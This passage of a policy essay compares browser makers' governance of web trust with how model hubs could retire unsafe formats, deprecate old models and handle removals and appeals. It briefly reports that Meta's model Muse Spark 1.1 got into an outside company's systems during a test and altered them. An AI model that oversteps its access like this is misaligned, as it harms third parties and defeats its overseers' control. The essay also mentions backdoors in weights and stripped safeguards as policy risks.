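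A hub can convert other people's weights to a safe format without changing their values, whereas Google could not rewrite other people's Flash games. The 219 repositories that need forbidden functions accounted for about a fifth of pickle-only downloads. If the hub converted the other four fifths and programs chose the safe copies, the assumed 20% would drop to about 4% almost at once. The hub's staff would have to work with a few libraries such as flair, whose files contain more than weights, to get below 3%.

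Converting a pickle file requires opening it, so the hub should convert each file on an isolated machine and check that both versions contain the same numbers. The publisher's signature won't cover the new file, so the hub should display both files' hashes and invite the publisher to sign the safe copy.

An exception should name one repository and be public, so that a library can't quietly exempt everything its users load. The hub should also ask large companies what they use before it switches anything off. Many companies keep an internal copy of popular models, so the hub sees only one download of a file that thousands of employees may depend on. These companies could end up in the same position as Chrome's kiosk customers.

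### Old models with weak safeguards

No hub or developer appears to have tried to deprecate an old open-weight model the way browser makers deprecate a feature. The closest browser parallel is the abandoned website, because many models were uploaded by makers who no longer maintain them. Byers accepts that a substantial part of the web has nobody to update it, and holds that the vast majority of sites should keep working forever.

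With a file format, this matters little, since the hub can convert the file and the model will give the same answers as before. An old model with weak safeguards has no equivalent replacement. Its successor will behave differently, and the user may see no benefit in changing. The law firm from the earlier examples would have to retrain its adapter and repeat its tests, while the old model still works and costs nothing. Chrome can push a reluctant site owner to act by disabling the old feature, but no one can disable a model file on the firm's laptop.

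An end-of-support date would give a firm a reason to replace an old model. The developer would announce when it will stop investigating backdoors and other flaws in the model, as software companies do for old operating systems. The firm's insurer or clients could then refuse to accept the model after that date. A model library such as Ollama's could also provide the successor to anyone who requests a model family by name, while keeping the old version available under its full name. Companies that run models for paying customers can also switch the old version off, which removes it for customers without the hardware to run it themselves.

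None of this would persuade someone who values the old model because it refuses less. That person wants the weak safeguards, just as the advertiser wanted tracking, so a stricter successor only makes the old model more attractive.

How much that matters depends on what the model can do. Old models lose much of their appeal for hacking when better ones come out. GLM-5.3 is much better than GLM-5.2 at building attacks, so a serious attacker will prefer the newer model and strip its safeguards. Image models are a harder case because one that could make a convincing fake photograph of a real person in 2024 still can, and its users have no reason to upgrade. Hubs and legislators should deal with such models according to their purpose, whatever their age.

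## Keeping the gatekeepers accountable

A hub that retires a file format or bans a publisher makes a rule for millions of people who had no say in it. Browser makers have had this kind of power over the web since 1995, although no law gave it to them. They have often used it to protect users, but they also have commercial interests, and governments have begun to ask who supervises them.

### How private companies came to govern web trust

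In the early 1990s, many experts expected governments to decide which CAs people could trust. *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (Mueller, 2026) describes a 1994 proposal for a four-layer American system with a national authority at the top. Countries would either recognise one another's authorities or accept a global one, perhaps under a United Nations agency. In 1995 Utah passed a law that made a government agency the root CA, and several other American states and Malaysia copied it.

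Businesses moved faster than these plans. Netscape, which made the leading early browser, added encryption in 1995 so people could safely send card numbers to shops. Its September release came with a preset list of accepted CAs, as browsers still do. VeriSign, a CA founded that April, had sold more than 485,000 website certificates by the end of 2000. VeriSign and its rivals settled questions of liability through contracts, so they didn't need a new law.

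The American government also weakened its own case for regulating CAs. It wanted access to private keys so that its agencies could read encrypted messages, and in 1996 officials drafted a plan that tied CA regulation to that access. Public opposition to government control of keys helped keep the government out of certificates too. After the DigiNotar break-in in 2011, many people called on governments to step in, but browser makers and CAs tightened their own rules first.

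National borders have little effect on the resulting system. When Mueller sampled Chinese websites in 2025, foreign CAs, especially American ones, had issued a dominant share of the sites' certificates.

Browser makers gain a great deal from this arrangement because their users are safer and the CAs pay for most of the work. In *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet*, Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller report that one CA/Browser Forum participant put the cost of audits at up to $150,000 a year. Browser makers could run a single root list together, but each prefers to control the risks in its own product. Website owners, who have to install the certificates, have no vote in the Forum.

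A 2019 vote showed how much power the browser makers have. Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months. All seven participating browser makers voted in favour, but only 35% of the participating CAs did, so the proposal failed. Apple then announced that it would enforce the limit anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed. Srivastava and colleagues think the browser makers were arguably serving the public while the CAs defended private interests. That seems right on the merits, but because the browser makers could override the result, the vote was in practice only advisory.

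### Article 45 and state-approved certificates

DigiNotar also led to a European challenge to this arrangement. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Dutch government had to rely on Microsoft's goodwill to delay distrust of the CA, because important public services used its certificates. A government in that position has good reason to want a formal say in such decisions.

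The EU's eIDAS regulation covers electronic identity and related services. Each member state keeps a list of approved providers, which can issue qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs). A QWAC names the person or organisation behind a website. QWACs were introduced in 2014, but hardly anyone outside financial services used them. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise them.

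The final law dates from April 2024. Better Regulation's *Article 45 Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication* (2024) reproduces the main duties. Browsers must recognise QWACs and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way, and nobody may impose mandatory requirements on QWACs beyond those in the regulation. Article 45a, in the European Union's text, lets a browser maker depart from these duties only if it has "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or a certificate's integrity. The procedure is:

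1. The browser maker acts against the certificate or set of certificates.
2. It explains its concerns and its action in writing to the Commission, the national supervisor, the certificate's owner and its issuer.
3. The supervisor investigates.
4. If the supervisor leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end its action.

Critics feared that a government could get a CA on its own list to issue a false certificate and use it to spy on people's connections, and that browsers would be unable to refuse it. In 2023 more than 300 security experts signed a letter, quoted by The Record, asking lawmakers to keep Article 45 out of decisions about the keys that secure web traffic. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) asked lawmakers to restore an earlier passage that let browsers respond to breaches of security and privacy.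 The fear had some basis, because in 2019 Kazakhstan forced citizens to install a government root certificate on their devices.

Supporters argued that a QWAC, unlike an ordinary certificate, lets a shopper see which company runs a site, carries legal liability and is publicly supervised. ESD (2023), a group that backed the compromise, complained that opponents were repeating objections from 2021. It also pointed out that Mozilla, with about 3% of the browser market, was the only browser maker to sign the industry's letter. The point about Mozilla is fair as a description of who was campaigning, but it doesn't answer the security argument.

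The evidence that QWACs protect ordinary shoppers is thin. Browsers used to highlight a company's name if its certificate involved stricter identity checks. The major browsers had removed this display by 2020, after disputed studies found that it made little difference to users. Many of the experts Dikshit and colleagues interviewed thought QWACs would be more useful to trained staff and security software.

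A technical standard published in 2025 narrowed the dispute. It gives websites two ways to use a QWAC. A site can secure the connection with the QWAC itself, but only if the issuer is on both the browser's root list and a member state's list. Or it can secure the connection with an ordinary certificate and attach a separate QWAC that identifies the site's owner. Either way, browser makers still choose which CAs can secure a connection, so being on a national list is not enough to let a CA intercept traffic.

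Browser makers are now complying. Chromium's *Populate EUTL in TrustStoreChrome* shows that Chrome's code now uses the EU's lists to recognise QWAC issuers. Firefox supports QWACs from version 153, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), though Mozilla's bug tracker shows that this covers desktop computers but not Android. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) applies the standard from 6 January 2027 and repeats that browser makers remain free to secure web traffic as they see fit. But Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, wants approved providers to be exempt from joining browsers' root programs, which would reopen the question of who controls the connection.

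The compromise would suit model hubs. A government could keep a register of verified model publishers, and a hub could display that status beside the publisher's name and still be free to delete the publisher's malware. Article 45a's test for intervening would be worse to copy. The eMudhra keys would have met it easily, because anyone could verify that they were weak. Entrust's long record of late reports and broken promises might not have met it, since nobody had shown a breach. A regulator that wants hubs to act before anyone gets hurt should let them count a record of poor conduct as evidence.

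### Manifest V3 and ad blockers

In the Manifest V3 dispute, people suspected Google of using a security rule to help its own business. The new rules for Chrome extensions banned remotely hosted code, for well-supported reasons, but they also changed how ad blockers work. Previously, an ad blocker could inspect each request before the browser sent it and decide with its own code whether to block it. Now it normally gives Chrome a list of filtering rules in a fixed format, and Chrome does the blocking.

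Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, argued that this was faster and more private because an ad blocker no longer had to see every address a person's browser contacted. Critics replied that it did little to stop spying extensions, since Chrome still let extensions watch requests. The change restricted ad blockers more, because Chrome limited the number of rules and the fixed format couldn't express everything a program could.

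Nothing here proves that Google acted to protect its advertising. The main ad blockers released versions for Manifest V3, so people can still block ads in Chrome. But Mozilla kept the older blocking method when it adopted Manifest V3 in Firefox, so banning remote code did not require changing how ad blockers work. Google could have made the two changes separately and defended each with its own evidence, which would have either resolved much of the suspicion or confirmed it.

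Users who disliked the change could move to Firefox, though few people switch browsers over one feature. Outside supervision was stronger for third-party cookies, because Britain's competition regulator stepped in. Model hubs and runtimes will have similar conflicts of interest. A hub that also sells computing power, for instance, could find security reasons to restrict the formats that work best on a laptop. It should publish its evidence for such a rule, and ideally someone outside the company should check that evidence.

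### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai had tolerated AI models that depict real people for years before payment companies pushed it to ban them in May 2025. The payment companies succeeded where critics had failed because Civitai needed their services. Like browser makers, these companies are few and hard to replace.

The result was probably good for most of the people depicted, but the way it came about is a poor model for other decisions. Uploaders had no part in the dealings between Civitai and the payment companies. The ban on all models of real people was also broader than the harm, since it covered even an actor who had agreed to be depicted. A public procedure might have produced a rule based on consent, like the one Hugging Face already had. Civitai might also have found consent too hard to verify and banned all such models anyway, but it would have had to explain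 why.

Payment companies mainly want to avoid legal trouble and bad publicity, which are only loosely related to harm. Their pressure could make a hub delete the uncensored models that researchers use to build fraud filters, because those models also look bad in the news. This pressure does not affect people who share models for free. If payment companies want to set rules for models, they should at least publish the rules and give hubs time to contest or comply with a demand.

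### Excluding models by country

Another approach is to judge models by their country of origin. Many American startups and larger companies use Chinese open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that some Trump administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on these models. The chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned to defend open models. A government could instead bar Chinese models only from its own contract work and from sensitive infrastructure.

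The narrower step is easier to defend than it first looks. A backdoor in a model's weights can escape any amount of testing, so an agency that waits for proof of misconduct may act only after the damage is done. The Chinese government could pressure a developer within its reach. An agency that buys software for a power grid is also choosing a supplier for itself, so it can reasonably be more cautious than a hub that decides for everyone.

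Root programs have nevertheless judged CAs by their conduct rather than their country. Browser makers distrusted both China's WoSign and America's Symantec. When Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, it still trusted other Taiwanese CAs, and Taiwan's government could turn to them. A ban on all Taiwanese CAs would have punished companies that had done nothing wrong and left the government with no domestic supplier.

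| | Exclusion by country | Exclusion for documented conduct |
|---|---|---|
| What the decision-maker has to show | Where the developer is based | What the developer did |
| When it can act | Before anything goes wrong | After a failure, or a pattern of small ones |
| What the developer can do about it | Very little | Correct the problem and reapply |
| What it misses | Backdoors from developers elsewhere | Backdoors that nobody has found |

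A country rule is also harder to apply to models than to CAs. For instance, it is unclear whether r1-1776, a DeepSeek model retrained by the American company Perplexity, would count as Chinese. A hub often relies solely on the uploader to say which model an upload was built from, so a contractor could break the rule without knowing it.

The motive for a restriction also matters. The American officials suggested theirs in retaliation for distillation, because Chinese companies had allegedly trained their models on the outputs of American ones. That may be a legitimate trade complaint, but it is weak evidence about whether the Chinese models are safe to run.

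Banning models by country of origin seems defensible for the most sensitive government systems, if officials publish their reasons and review the ban regularly. It would be a bad rule for a public hub. Removing every Chinese model would delete many of the best open-weight models and give their developers no reason to improve. Z.ai, for example, delayed GLM-5.3 for testing, but a hub with this rule would have removed the model anyway.

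### Who loses when access is limited

Countries without large data centres would lose the most if open weights were unavailable. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters and China about 15%. A university or ministry elsewhere usually can't train a leading model, but it can download a small open one and adapt it to a local language. Otherwise, it would have to send its data to a foreign company and accept that company's terms. Falling prices don't solve this, because the company can still change its terms or shut a country out.

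Gomes also argues that limits on access can make people less safe. If a government blocks the supervised routes, people turn to informal copies or to providers in countries with weaker rules, and the authorities see less of what they do. The main evidence is a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That shows how people respond to limits on hardware. They would probably get around limits on models faster, because a copied model file is much easier to move than a crate of chips, but the smuggling case doesn't measure this.

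MacCarthy replies to this kind of argument by objecting that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently left out open models, though he calls a ban on them "a terrible idea." His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got into an outside company's systems during a test and altered them. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt that version from the same checks.

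The usual objection to reviewing open models is that anyone can strip the safeguards afterward. MacCarthy answers that people can remove them from closed models too. This is true, but a closed model's developer can still watch for misuse and cut off an account. A better answer is to review open models with their refusals removed.

MacCarthy and Gomes disagree most about what to do about models that fail. MacCarthy would ban them. He argues that a ban would work on hubs and cloud companies within reach of American law, and would push the models underground, where ordinary businesses wouldn't look for them. Gomes would rather put controls in the chips. A ban could work fairly well for models too large for most people to run themselves, but much less well for models that fit on a laptop.

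A review that can end in a ban also needs its own rules. MacCarthy describes the administration's programme as secretive and "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or other penalties. Foreign and small developers would be at a particular disadvantage if they had to guess what the reviewers wanted. If the government published its tests, a researcher in Brazil could run them before building on a model and challenge the result if it looked wrong.

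### Safeguards from the browser record

Browser makers' decisions have been easiest to defend when outsiders could check them. The table sets out what a hub or regulator could borrow.

| Safeguard | Browser example | Equivalent for models |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Entrust knew which rules it had to follow | A written rule for each kind of removal |
| Public evidence | Anyone could verify that eMudhra's keys were weak | The file's hash, the test and the result |
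| Notice | Four months for Entrust; none for eMudhra's weak keys | None for malware, months for a file format |
| Appeal | Google left open Entrust's return | A second reviewer and a deadline |
| More than one gatekeeper | Firefox kept the older method for ad blockers | Separate decisions by each hub and runtime |

A hub should withhold some evidence from the public, such as a working attack or the name of a woman whose former boyfriend made a deepfake model of her. It can give these details privately to whoever hears the appeal.

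Appeal is the weakest part of the browser record. A CA that a browser company has removed can argue its case in public and reapply, but the same company judges the case. Some removals are mistaken, and Google has reinstated some extensions that it had removed for malware. Article 45a improves on this by bringing in an outside supervisor, but it sets no deadline for the investigation. An expert in the study by Dikshit and colleagues suggested a single European contact point, perhaps the EU's cybersecurity agency, so that urgent cases would follow the same route in every country.

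A hub could start more simply by having someone who wasn't involved in the first decision answer each appeal within, say, 14 days. A file suspected of containing malware would stay offline in the meantime, because a mistaken removal delays its publisher by two weeks, while restoring the file too early could expose users' passwords. A model removed over a disputed reading of the rules could stay available behind a login. For publishers with many users, the hub should also pay for an outside reviewer and publish how often that person overrules its staff.

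Having several gatekeepers protects people from one company's bad judgement, but it also gives harmful files more places to remain available. Malicious extensions, for example, stayed in Microsoft's store long after Google had removed their Chrome versions. Root programs handle this better because browser makers share incident reports and then decide separately. If Hugging Face, ModelScope and Ollama shared a public record of the evidence behind their removals, each could act on a warning within days and still decline to copy a removal it thought was wrong.
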